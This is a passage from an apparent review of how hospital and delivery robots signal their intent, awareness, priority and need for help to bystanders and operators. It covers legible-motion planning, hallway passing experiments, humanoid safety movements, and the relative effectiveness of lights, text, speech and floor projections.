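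Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, separates what a robot conveys about itself from what it conveys about the person. The information about itself covers its purpose, its task, how it analyses data and how it understands its surroundings. The information about the person covers who is responsible for which part of the work, and whether the person is tired, overloaded or distressed. The distinction is useful because a robot meeting a nurse at a doorway could display its route and speed clearly and still leave her unsure whether it had detected her.

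The frameworks define intent differently. Pascher and colleagues use the word for all four of their types, so a robot that reports its own fault is communicating an intent. For Lyons, the "intentional model" mainly covers why people built the robot. Chen and colleagues put the robot's next action at level 1, along with its state. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) uses the same three levels of situation awareness but puts planned actions at level 3. A designer providing only level 1 information would therefore include "I am going into this ward" under the first scheme but not the second.

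Bystanders ask what a robot is for. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) describes how people in New York City reacted to two robotic rubbish bins. They wanted to know whether the bins were a commercial product, an art project or public infrastructure, because the answer would change how they behaved towards the bins.

Researchers also classify awareness differently. Pascher and colleagues count it as a state, Lyons devotes half of his framework to information about the person, and the 2014 model has no level for it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revises that model to make communication two-way. One of its examples is a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers and displays its estimate of what the squad is doing. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024)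 adds that the robot should act on what it learns from the person.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) contrasts Chen's levels with Lyons's dimensions. Designers who use levels can be tempted to keep adding information until they reach the top, although Chen and colleagues say that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. None of the three frameworks has a separate category for priority, probably because Chen and Lyons, like most of the papers in the review, focused on supervisors, who do not negotiate right of way with the machine as pedestrians do.

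### Awareness without intent

Suppose a light on the robot turns green when its sensors detect a person. A nurse sees the green light and walks out in front of it, assuming that because the robot has detected her, it will stop. One of the twelve participants in *More than just a Tool* (2024), a study of attitudes to delivery robots, reasoned the same way, saying that the robot clearly "had full perception and should have been able to stop".

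This inference would be wrong on some pavements in Seoul. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), which appears to draw on the same fieldwork as *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, reports that when a delivery robot detected a person in its way, it usually honked or played a recorded request to let the robot pass. The robots drove silently round dogs, signs and parcels. One honked repeatedly at a man handing out leaflets who was absorbed in his phone, but quietly drove round a barking dog.

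An awareness signal is therefore safe on its own only if the robot yields to everyone it detects. In that case, a signal that means "I will wait for you" conveys the same thing and leaves people less to infer. Signaling intent without awareness is less misleading. A turn signal shows where the robot is going whether or not it has detected anyone, and most people know from cars that a turn signal doesn't mean the vehicle will stop.

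### Intent that changes after the announcement

Robots revise their plans when their sensors register something new, so any announcement can go out of date. If a robot signals to a nurse that it is coming through a doorway and then stops, she loses a few seconds waiting. It is more dangerous for the robot to signal that it will wait and then set off, because she may already be in the doorway. After offering to yield, the robot should therefore wait until she has passed or has clearly gone elsewhere, and it should signal again before it moves.

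Designers can reduce the number of announcements a robot has to withdraw by having it announce its plans later. Suppose the planning software revises its route at random moments, on average once every ten seconds. The chance that an announcement still holds after $t$ seconds is $e^{-t/10}$, which is 82 per cent after two seconds and 61 per cent after five. Early announcements give people more time to react but are wrong more often. Designers can ease this trade-off by having the robot announce early only the part of its plan that is unlikely to change, for example that it will stop at the door whatever it does next.

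A robot will sometimes change its plan after announcing it. Pascher and colleagues point out that when a temporary message disappears, this shows that it no longer applies. But that only works for people who are still watching. A nurse who has glanced at "I will wait" and turned back to her patient will not see the message disappear, so the robot needs to announce the change as well. The review describes an experiment by Bolano and colleagues in which a robot arm announced its new destination aloud in addition to showing its motion on screens. People understood its movements better, including when it had to change course to avoid a collision.

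### Uncertainty and requests for help

Operators can often act on a robot's uncertainty. In Lyons's example, a search-and-rescue robot reports that its sensors are less reliable at detecting signs of life in mountains, so the operator can send a different machine or a human search party. Operators who teach robots new tasks need similar information. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. In one method for narrowing this gap, a robot arm gives two demonstrations in which it reaches for a chair leg but carries it to a different place each time. The teacher can infer that the robot has learned to pick up the leg but not where to put it.

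A bystander can do little with a robot's estimate of its own certainty. If the robot displayed that it was 70 per cent certain a nurse was coming out, she would not know whether to go. It would be more useful for the robot to wait and show that it is waiting. Showing uncertainty makes sense when the bystander can resolve it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested whether passers-by would help a stuck robot. On their university campus in Sydney, they steered a robot resembling a delivery robot up to a puddle with leaves in it and stopped it there, as if its software could not tell whether it was safe to go on. A pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a description of the problem and a request for help. The researchers later added a waving flag, and then a beep. In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped 29 times. About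 13,000 people walked past, judging by average foot traffic at the three sites.

The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot but moved on. Nine had not realised it needed help, and some had taken the flag for a greeting or the beep for a warning to keep clear. Three were in a hurry. The other nine had understood that the robot was in difficulty, but five of them thought they were not meant to interact with someone else's property and three felt unqualified. A request for help therefore has to convey what the person can do and that they are allowed to do it. It should also show which replies the robot can process. One participant in *More than just a Tool* might have helped if they had known the robot could respond to their voice.

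Sometimes a robot should ask people to leave it alone. Two of the people who helped in Sydney pushed the robot forward, which would be a bad idea with a loaded 400 kg cart. A robot of that size would do better to display "Do not move me, staff are coming".

### Right of way

*A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* has the robot wait outside a narrow doorway if the person arrives first. The robot may not need to signal anything when one of them is clearly ahead, but when both are three metres away, the rule does not settle who goes first, and the robot has to show that it is yielding.

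*Is Robot Labor Labor?* uses the term "robot privilege" for the unspoken expectation that people on pavements will yield to robots. A man distributing leaflets in Seoul said of one robot, "That thing only goes straight. People go around." *Walking with Robots* finds people making similar accommodations in studies of delivery robots from Europe, the United States and South Korea.

A World Economic Forum article from September 2025 argues that the opposite rule, under which robots yield to people, is also inadequate. Its examples are a robot rushing supplies to a cardiac patient, an automated wheelchair whose passenger cannot steer it, and a robot that guides a blind person. These robots need different messages. People can see the wheelchair's passenger and give it the same room as any other wheelchair, and they can usually see the guide robot's user. But they cannot tell whether a supply robot's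 closed drawer holds emergency medicine or a meal. A robot most needs to signal its priority when people cannot see the reason for it, but that is also when its operator can most easily exaggerate the urgency.

One question in the article is how an authority could verify that a robot is carrying medical supplies. If a blue marker gets a robot through a crowd faster and costs nothing to display, every delivery company has a strong incentive to display it, even on robots with no urgent cargo. Pedestrians would soon learn that most robots with the marker carry ordinary deliveries such as lunch, and would stop making way even for the few with urgent cargo. Sirens keep their meaning largely because the law reserves them for emergency services. A similar rule for robots would probably require a log of every use of the marker, which an inspector could compare with the delivery orders. Enforcement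 would be easier in a hospital, where one organisation runs the robots and can check which department keeps marking routine samples as urgent.

The article notes that sirens would be unbearable on delivery robots. It suggests instead distinctive colours or symbols, gentle chirps like those at pedestrian crossings, and phone alerts for people with impaired sight or hearing. It also warns that priority could become a premium service that lets wealthier customers' robots bypass everyone else.

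The hardest case in the article is a medical robot that would have to pass very close to a pedestrian to avoid a critical delay. The robot can send a priority message asking her to step aside, but it cannot assume that she has heard the message or is able to move. Priority can therefore determine who waits, but it should not reduce the distance the robot keeps from people.

### How much is too much

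A message takes time and attention, but it can apparently save people effort when it spares them a search. In *Help or Hindrance*, Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025) had teams of three or four practise resuscitation on a manikin with a robotic crash cart, which held emergency supplies and was controlled by an experimenter. In a pilot study, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and participants often rummaged through the drawers while waiting for the sentence to end. The researchers numbered the drawers and cut the phrase to "Drawer 1". In the main study, with 84 participants, the cart named the right drawer aloud and blinked its lights as a reminder to give medication. Teams reported a lower workload with this cart than with one that gave no cues. In another clinical simulation, *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) found lower mental demand and effort with a robot that spoke.

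A robot's messages can also add effort when they repeat what people already know. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 32 people work with a robot in a mock grocery store and a mock hospital laboratory. For half of them, the robot confirmed aloud what it had understood before acting, and for the rest it acted without confirming. In each half, it understood some participants correctly and misunderstood others. Confirmations raised the effort people reported, and misunderstandings raised it much more. In the hospital task, where errors had more serious consequences, confirmations added slightly less effort.

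These estimates may be unreliable because the standard errors for confirmation, severity and their combined effect are all 0.002. That is implausibly small for 32 people and can be a sign that the statistical model did not fit properly. The interviews still support the general point, as people found extra communication reassuring in some situations and tiring in others, partly depending on the stakes.

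An extra detail can cancel the benefit operators get from the others. The 2018 revision of Chen's model describes an experiment in which software recommended new routes for a convoy. Participants who saw a brief reason, such as dense fog ahead, were less inclined to accept the recommendations uncritically. When the display added that the fog report was an hour old, they became about as complacent as participants who had seen no reason. The report's age was relevant, but they may not have known how to interpret it. In the simulation with the supply-carrying robot, adding information about uncertainty to an already full display did not improve people's understanding.

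### The smallest sufficient set

A message is worth sending if the recipient would act differently without it and has time to act on it. By this test, a bystander at a doorway needs to be told only who goes first and, if the robot cannot move, what she should do about it. "I will wait for you" already implies that the robot is working and has detected her, so separate signals for these would add little. Once she knows that she can go, she does not need to know the robot's destination. In a wider corridor, where nobody has to wait, she needs to know not who goes first but which side the robot will pass on. The robot's purpose, its owner and a phone number can go on a printed label, which takes up none of the two seconds she has to act.

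This set might be too small when several people are present. Pascher and colleagues found that nearly all studies involve one person and one robot, but people may be waiting on both sides of a ward door, and "I will wait for you" does not show which of them the robot is addressing. The robot may then have to indicate a direction as well, or wait until everyone has passed.

An operator needs more: the robot's state, its current task, any change of plan, the limits that affect this job, and a specific request when it needs help. Operators do not need all of this all the time. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* suggests that people who know a task well can infer most of what they need from minimal cues, and that fuller information is most useful during planning or when uncertainty is high. Earlier studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that as people became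 familiar with robots, they expected the robots to drop their confirmations. Operators can also look up details on a screen.

A nurse needs the operator's set of messages when she stands at the robot's touchpad and the bystander's set when she meets the robot at the door, where she has two seconds and nothing to supervise. The robot should therefore choose its messages based on the situation. It then doesn't have to determine whether the person coming through the door is a nurse or a visitor.

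## Motion as a message

Designers can leave out lights and a voice, but a delivery robot has to move, and people will interpret how it moves. A nurse at a doorway starts guessing what the robot will do as soon as she sees it move, before it shows a light or speaks. If it slows down, she may think it is offering to wait, even if its software has only slowed it for a bump in the floor.

People often see meaning in robot movements that were not meant to convey any. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), a robot arm sometimes reached for a cup along a twisting path that its software had assembled from random samples. One participant thought the robot was searching before it made its choice, another thought it was "playing on purpose", and a third said it had "tricked me". Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) likewise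 observe in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* that people read the motion of robots with many joints as expressive, whether or not it was intended to be. Pascher and colleagues warn that each type of robot conveys information in its own way, which makes misreadings more likely.

### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of motion that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

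Suppose a corridor opens into a hall with two ward doors in the far wall, and a robot has a delivery for the left one. The porter who sent it expects it to drive straight there, because people generally expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. A visitor in the hall doesn't know which door it is going to. For the first metre or two, the direct routes to the two doors look much alike, so he learns little about the robot's goal from predictable motion. If the robot swung out to the left first, he would recognise its goal sooner, but the porter might wonder what it was doing.

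Efficient motion and legible motion no longer conflict when the goals are far enough apart. If the two doors were at opposite ends of a corridor, setting off towards one would rule out the other, so the most efficient motion would also be the most legible.

### How an observer infers the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, turned the idea into a method that planning software can use. It needs a model of the observer, which gives the probability that he assigns to each possible goal $G$ after seeing part of the robot's path:

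$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\;P(G)$$

Here $S$ is the robot's starting point, $Q$ is where it is now, and $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path it has taken between them. $C$ is the cost of that path, for example its length. $V_G(Q)$ and $V_G(S)$ are the lowest possible costs of reaching the goal $G$ from $Q$ and from $S$. $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved, and $Z$ scales the probabilities so they add up to one.

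The numerator depends on the cost of the whole trip to $G$, given the path so far, and the denominator depends on the cost of the best trip the robot could have made there. A goal therefore keeps a high probability as long as the robot's path makes sense as the beginning of a trip to it. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when $Z$ scales the result, and the probabilities then depend on how much closer the robot has come to each goal.

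The legibility of a complete path $\xi$ is a weighted average of the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's actual goal, $G_R$, along the way:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G_R \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the robot's position at time $t$. The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start, because the goal becomes obvious towards the end of almost any path. A planner for predictable motion looks for the path with the lowest cost $C$, whereas one for legible motion looks for the path with the highest score.

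To put numbers on the hall, let the robot start at (0, 0), with the left door at (−3, 4) and the right door at (3, 4), all in metres. Both doors are 5 metres away, cost is path length, and the visitor considers them equally likely at first. If the robot drives 1 metre straight towards the left door, it comes 1 metre closer to that door and also 0.18 metres closer to the right one. The visitor's probability for the left door is then

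$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0.18}} \approx 0.69$$

If it drives 1 metre directly sideways to the left instead, it comes only 0.53 metres closer to the left door, but it moves 0.66 metres away from the right one. The probability rises to

$$\frac{e^{0.53}}{e^{0.53} + e^{-0.66}} \approx 0.77$$

The sideways start makes the robot's goal clearer but makes less progress towards it. The robot then has 4.47 metres left to drive, so its whole path is 5.47 metres instead of 5.

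| Distance travelled | Probability of the left door, straight path | Probability of the left door, sideways for 1 m and then straight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 m | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 m | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The advantage is gone after 3 metres, so the score depends on how much weight the designer gives the beginning. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three points in the table, the straight path scores 0.79 and the other path scores 0.83.

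The detour gives the visitor little extra time. If he acts once he is 75 per cent sure, he can do so after the robot has travelled 0.93 metres instead of 1.30. At 1 m/s that gives him a little under 0.4 seconds more, but the robot arrives almost half a second later. The detour may be worth it if he is standing in front of one of the doors and has to decide whether to move, but in an empty hall it only delays the robot.

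### The tea-order experiment

The 2015 experiment tested whether legible motion helps people who have to act on it. Dragan and colleagues asked 18 participants to prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of several coloured cups, and the participant gathered the ingredients of the matching colour. Participants did not know in advance which cup the robot would fetch, so they had to infer it from the arm's motion.

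Each participant worked with three types of motion. The legible and predictable types came from planners like those described above. The third, functional motion, only reached the cup and avoided collisions. The decisive test was the third of four orders, when the cups stood close together and far from the robot. Participants identified the cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They were by far the slowest with functional motion, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths, so an average one would probably have done better.

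The time saved did not clearly shorten the whole task. Fifteen participants finished sooner with legible than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Video recordings showed that some people guessed the right cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. With practice, they may come to rely on their early guesses. The researchers also gave all the movements the same duration, so the results do not include any extra time the robot might need for the longer path of legible motion.

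Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable, and some described the direct path as inefficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, deciding that the legible motion was what they would have expected because it had made their work easier. To check, they showed videos to 16 other people who had nothing to infer, and about 70 per cent of the choices then favoured the predictable motion. A questionnaire asking whether a robot moved "as expected" may therefore measure how easily people could work with it.

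This method works well with cups on a table because there are few possible goals, and the observer sits still and needs no response from the robot. None of these conditions holds in a corridor, where the person watching the robot is also walking towards it.

### Signalling the side instead of the destination

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway can usually see that it is heading for the other end, but she also needs to know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested whether a robot's motion should signal its destination or the side it will pass on. In a hallway built for the study, 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, 45 people walked back and forth to put stickers on easel pads while a wheeled robot drove the opposite way at 0.33 m/s.

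The robot used five strategies, one per trial. In the first, it made its destination legible, as in the earlier research. In the second, it signalled a passing side, chosen at random beforehand, by steering towards a point to the left or right of the end of the hallway. In the third, it signalled in the same way but chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take, and updated the choice as she walked. In the fourth, Social Momentum, it reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging from their movements around each other. In the fifth, it only avoided collisions.

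The researchers recorded when the robot and the person in each encounter were securely on course to pass with their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. They measured this as the time remaining until the two were closest. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did, and participants rated its competence on a nine-point scale.

| Strategy | Safe passing distance settled, seconds before the closest point | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating |
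|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Collision avoidance only | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

The participants walked at about 1.1 m/s, so they and the robot approached each other at roughly 1.4 m/s. When the robot used Social Momentum, they settled how to pass while still more than two metres apart, compared with at the last step when it used collision avoidance alone. Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. In a hallway the most direct path to the far end is already the most legible one, so the robot kept to the middle, and participants complained that it "ignored my location".

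The passing-side strategies may have worked because the robot got out of the way, whether or not anyone understood the signal. The time measure cannot separate these explanations, because the predicted gap widens when either party moves aside. The best available check is the strategy in which the robot chose a side at random. Its success cannot be explained by the robot accommodating people, because the choice did not depend on the person's preferred side and matched the usual passing side in only about half the encounters. People still settled the encounter almost a second earlier than with collision avoidance alone. The robot did 18 per cent of the avoiding, compared with 14 per cent, which seems too small a difference to explain all of the gain.

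However, participants rated the robot that picked a side at random no more competent than the one that only avoided collisions, and one remarked that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". They gave higher ratings only when it also adapted to them. An early signal seems to be enough to coordinate with people, but the robot apparently also has to adapt to them to be seen as more competent.

Goyal and colleagues then repeated three of the strategies with 45 new participants, who listened to recorded passages and answered questions on a phone as they walked. They rated all three strategies about equally but moved differently with each. They settled the encounter 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adapted passing side and 0.81 seconds with collision avoidance alone. Legible motion can apparently influence people who are hardly thinking about the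 robot, which would be valuable on a ward. But the robot was slow, each person met it alone, and nobody had to decide who would go first.

When a nurse and a robot meet at a doorway that fits only one of them, they have to settle who goes first, not which side to pass on. The robot's motion therefore has to show whether it will wait. Stopping well short of the door and off to one side would probably show that it is waiting more clearly than stopping right in front of the door, where it also looks ready to go through.

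A robot can also use motion to acknowledge what a person has communicated. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that people steer while its software infers which goal they want and helps them reach it. The robot exaggerates its motion towards the inferred goal, so users can see whether it is the right one and hand over control sooner. In the physical experiment, this reduced users' effort by 27 per cent.

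### Where the observer model goes wrong

All these methods depend on the software having the right model of the observer. In the hall, the planner considered two doors. Suppose there is also a supply room further to the left, at (−7, 4), which the nurse knows about but the planner's model leaves out. If she starts out considering all three doors equally likely, she gives the left ward door a probability of 0.42 after the robot moves 1 metre straight towards it. If the robot moves 1 metre sideways instead, she gives that door 0.37 and the supply room 0.51, so the movement meant to clarify the robot's intent misleads her. A designer could add the supply room to the model, but couldn't add every place a visitor might think the robot is going.

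The model also overestimates how much exaggeration helps. If the robot drove 3 metres sideways before turning towards the left door, the two-door model would put the visitor's probability for that door at 0.96, about what he would have reached by then on the straight path. The robot would also have to drive 7 metres in all, and a real observer might decide long before the turn that it was lost. Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far their planner could depart from the expected path, and tested the limit on people with no experience of the robot. Exaggeration made the goal easier to recognise within the limit, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's intent. The limit presumably depends on the setting, since a robot that swerves on a polished hospital floor may look as if it has a faulty wheel.

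The model can also be wrong about how attentive a person is. Goyal and colleagues account for attention in their version of the formula by dividing every cost by a number $\lambda$, which is higher for a more distracted person. With $\lambda = 1$, the two-door example is unchanged. With $\lambda = 2$, the straight metre gives a probability of 0.60 and the sideways metre 0.64, and as $\lambda$ grows, both approach 0.5, which is a guess. A robot could in principle exaggerate its motion more when someone is looking at a phone, but its software would have to estimate $\lambda$ during the encounter, which Goyal and colleagues leave for future work.

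Different observers may need different movements. A person standing midway between the two doors sees the robot shift by about 14 degrees when it drives 1 metre sideways, and by about 11 degrees when it goes straight towards the left door, so the exaggeration works for her. A second person, 6 metres to the left of the robot's starting point, sees the same sideways movement come directly at him, with no shift across his view, and may conclude that the robot is coming for him. Researchers have built planners that take one person's viewpoint into account, but a movement that is clear from one side of a room can remain ambiguous from another. The porter who knows the destination would prefer no exaggeration.

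A robot most needs people to cooperate in dense crowds, but legible motion is harder there. A swerve to the left may signal a passing side to one person and block another, and an observer can't tell whether the robot is signalling or just avoiding somebody. The robot also has less room to move. In the middle of the 1.85-metre hallway used for the turn-signal experiment, a robot 0.6 metres wide can move only about 0.6 metres to either side, and a lunchtime crowd may leave it even less.

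### A safety movement that looks like fear

People can interpret a humanoid robot's whole body. In September 2026, Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a two-legged robot for factories and warehouses, in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). Its predecessors had to work behind physical barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). In *Built for the Real World*, the company says its third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety, so a person had to notice the danger and press it. Digit 5 detects people itself and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", in the company's words.

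Sitting down reduces the danger of a two-legged robot falling on someone if it loses power, but *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) described the same movement as cowering. Tangermann reports that in the company's promotional video, the robot "drops to its knees" in apparent fear when a person comes round a corner, which he found "oddly reassuring".

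One journalist's joke about a video is weak evidence of how workers would react. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) described Digit 5 as still in development in November 2026, and Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, expects it to ship in 2027. Still, the joke shows how readily an observer can interpret a safety function as an emotion in a robot with knees.

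The misreading may be harmless, or even useful. Someone who thinks the robot is afraid will expect it to give way, and it does. Cohen and colleagues used bowing, crouching and sitting as signs that a four-legged robot would yield. However, viewers predicted its next action correctly only about 44 per cent of the time from body movements, much less often than from text or speech. Two other readings would cause more trouble. A worker who thought the robot was a coward might habitually walk straight at it, and would then depend entirely on its sensors. Another might think it had collapsed and come closer to help, which could keep it down longer.

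A seated robot can hardly use motion to signal that it is about to stand, because by the time anyone sees the movement, the robot has already started. Standing up does take a moment, so people nearby get more notice than they would from a wheeled robot pulling away. Agility's Digit 5 instead gives visual and auditory cues when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal.

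## Lights, text, speech and projections

A delivery robot that has stopped at a door, or a humanoid that is sitting down, can convey little through movement. Its designers can instead give it explicit signals, which it produces only to inform people. These signals can be lights, sounds, text, speech or projections. Any of them can communicate "I will wait for you", but each works only under certain conditions.

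| Channel | How it could carry "I will wait for you" | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Light | A strip that pulses in an agreed colour | Line of sight, and a person who has learned the code |
| Text or symbol | The words, or a walking figure, on a screen | Line of sight, large enough characters and, for words, a common language |
| Speech | The spoken sentence | Quiet, hearing, a common language and time to listen |
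| Other sound | A chime | Quiet, hearing, and a person who knows what the chime means |
| Floor projection | A line on the floor where the robot will stop | Free floor, dim enough light, and a person who looks down |
| Augmented reality | The robot's path, drawn over the person's view of the room | A headset or phone that receives the robot's plans |

The meaning of a light is arbitrary. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, put a pulsing white light on a simulated car to show that it was giving way. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, put one on a robot to show that it needed attention. Someone who had learned the car's signal would think the robot was giving way and walk past without helping it.

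People may not understand a signal on a robot even if they know it from cars. *Familiar Acoustic Cues for Legible Service Robots* reports that people in the corridor experiment did not understand the robot's LED turn signals until they had briefly seen the robot use them. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) similarly found that pedestrians understood an automated car's display better after someone had explained it, but nobody will have explained a robot's signals to hospital visitors.

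People can understand words without learning a code, but words take up space or time. Ergonomists commonly recommend letters that span about a third of a degree of the reader's view. When the nurse and the robot are six metres apart, the letters must be 3.5 centimetres high to meet that recommendation. "I will wait for you" would then be more than 40 centimetres long and would just fit across the front of a robot 60 centimetres wide. Speech reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but the same sentence takes well over a second to say, and the nurse has only two seconds.

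### Four channels on one robot

Cohen and colleagues compared body movement, lights, text and speech on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They produced 78 videos of about ten seconds each, in which the robot met people at a crosswalk, turned, passed someone or started to move. In each scenario, the robot followed the same basic path and only its signals changed. It could lean to one side or crouch, switch on a light, display a phrase such as "TURNING LEFT", or speak that phrase. Some videos combined signals, and some had none.

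The researchers recruited 210 people online, and each watched ten videos. After each video, they predicted what the robot would do next, choosing from six options: turn left, turn right, go straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop or stay stopped, or something else. They also rated their confidence in the answer and their trust in the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

Viewers chose correctly about 14 per cent of the time with no signal, 44 per cent with body movement, 58 per cent with lights, 82 per cent with speech and 88 per cent with text. Picking one of six options at random would give 17 per cent, so viewers who saw no signal did about as well as chance. The videos without a signal probably contained few clues about what came next, because the path stayed the same within each scenario, so this result doesn't show that people can't read a robot in a corridor without a signal.

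Viewers' confidence was a poor measure of how well they had understood the robot. Those who saw the silent robot rated their confidence at about 4.7 on average, above the middle of the scale, but were wrong roughly six times in seven. When the robot used body movement, viewers were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at 4.2. A nurse's confidence that she knows what a silent robot is about to do may therefore be unfounded.

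The high scores for text and speech are partly due to the study's design. Viewers who read "TURNING LEFT" only had to find "Turn Left" in the list of answers, and the researchers had enlarged the display in the videos to make it visible. Other phrases took more thought. "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING", for example, left viewers to infer that the robot would wait. The result shows that people can read or hear a short phrase and act on it, but not whether they would notice the phrase on a knee-high robot while pushing a bed.

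Clear signals evidently helped people predict what the robot would do. Combining matching signals made people more confident in their predictions than a single explicit signal did, but no more accurate. Average trust ranged from about 4.5 with no signal to just over 5 with text or speech, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### From the screen to the museum

Schreiter and colleagues tested their signals both on video and in person. They used a wheeled robot with a built-in LED strip. In some trials they also mounted a small humanoid figure, a NAO, on top of it, which could speak, point and turn its head. The robot gave five messages. One, that it was idle, took the form of a steady green pulse or a seated figure. The other four were these:

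| Message | LED strip | Humanoid figure | Read as intended, LEDs | Read as intended, figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for attention | White pulse | Waves and asks for assistance | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn left | Yellow light sweeping along the strip | Looks and points left, says "Turning left" | 33% | 77% |
| Error | Red pulse | Shakes its head, crosses its arms, says that something went wrong | 77% | 91% |
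| Blocked by an obstacle | Red pulse | Points at the obstacle and asks someone to clear it | 77% | 54% |

The percentages combine the answers of 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich, who watched the real robot. On average, online participants read 65% of the messages correctly, compared with 35% for museum visitors. Schreiter and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, distractions and awkward viewing angles, and found that accuracy fell most for the LEDs. Online participants could also replay the videos. Differences in the two groups' backgrounds may explain some of the gap, but probably not all 30 percentage points.

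Communication would probably be even harder in a hospital. The participants had come to an exhibit to watch a robot communicate, and the researchers had screened off the area from other visitors. A sound also marked the start and end of each message. A nurse in a doorway would have no warning that a message was coming and would have other things to look at.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that videos may overestimate explicit signals, and the drop in the museum study suggests that they do so by a wide margin. Their figures of 82 and 88 per cent are best read as what speech and text can achieve when someone is watching closely. Their ranking of the channels is more credible, since a talking robot also outperformed lights in the museum study. But Schreiter and colleagues did not test written text, and their robot gestured while it spoke, so the voice alone may not explain its advantage.

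For simple states such as errors, people answered wrongly 23 per cent of the time with the LEDs and 9 per cent with the figure, a statistically significant difference, and they also found the figure easier to interpret. These results contradict Schreiter and colleagues' conclusion that LEDs are "equally effective" for such states. A sounder conclusion would be that a red light works much better for an error than a yellow one does for a turn, probably because people know red as a warning from traffic lights and household electronics.

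The LEDs seemed to convey the obstacle message best, with 77 per cent of answers counted as correct, compared with 54 per cent for the figure with speech and 28 per cent with its voice switched off. But the list of answers had no option for a blocked path, and the researchers counted "an error occurred" as correct. Someone who had understood the spoken request might reasonably have answered that the robot was trying to get attention. The LEDs gave the same red pulse for an obstacle as for an internal fault, so people who read it as an error may not have known that they could help by moving something. The result therefore shows which signal looked more like a fault. A follow-up that counted how many people cleared the obstacle would be more useful.

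The researchers recommend simple lights for a robot's status and speech with gestures for what it is about to do. This makes sense for operators, who can learn what a few colours mean. Following the recommendation at the doorway would mean using speech, although the 20-word obstacle request would take about eight seconds to say.

### Drawing on the floor and over the view

None of these signals shows whom the robot is addressing, which matters when people are waiting on both sides of a ward door. *A projection-based approach for clarifying interaction partners in human-robot communication* describes a robot that projects onto the floor an area that encloses itself and the people it is speaking to. In an experiment, participants could tell whom the robot was addressing much more clearly with the projection than when it only turned its body towards them, and they preferred the projection.

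A projection can also reach a place before the robot does, so an arrow on the floor of a doorway could warn a nurse who cannot yet see the robot behind the wall. In a field experiment reported in *Spatial Augmented Reality as a Method for a Mobile Robot*, people understood projected arrows and a simplified map of where the robot was going. The benefit in daily use may be modest. *Communicating robot intentions* reports a test in which 30 people met a robot that already steered around them considerately. Adding a projector raised the robot's usability by 6 per cent and people's comfort by 12 per cent.

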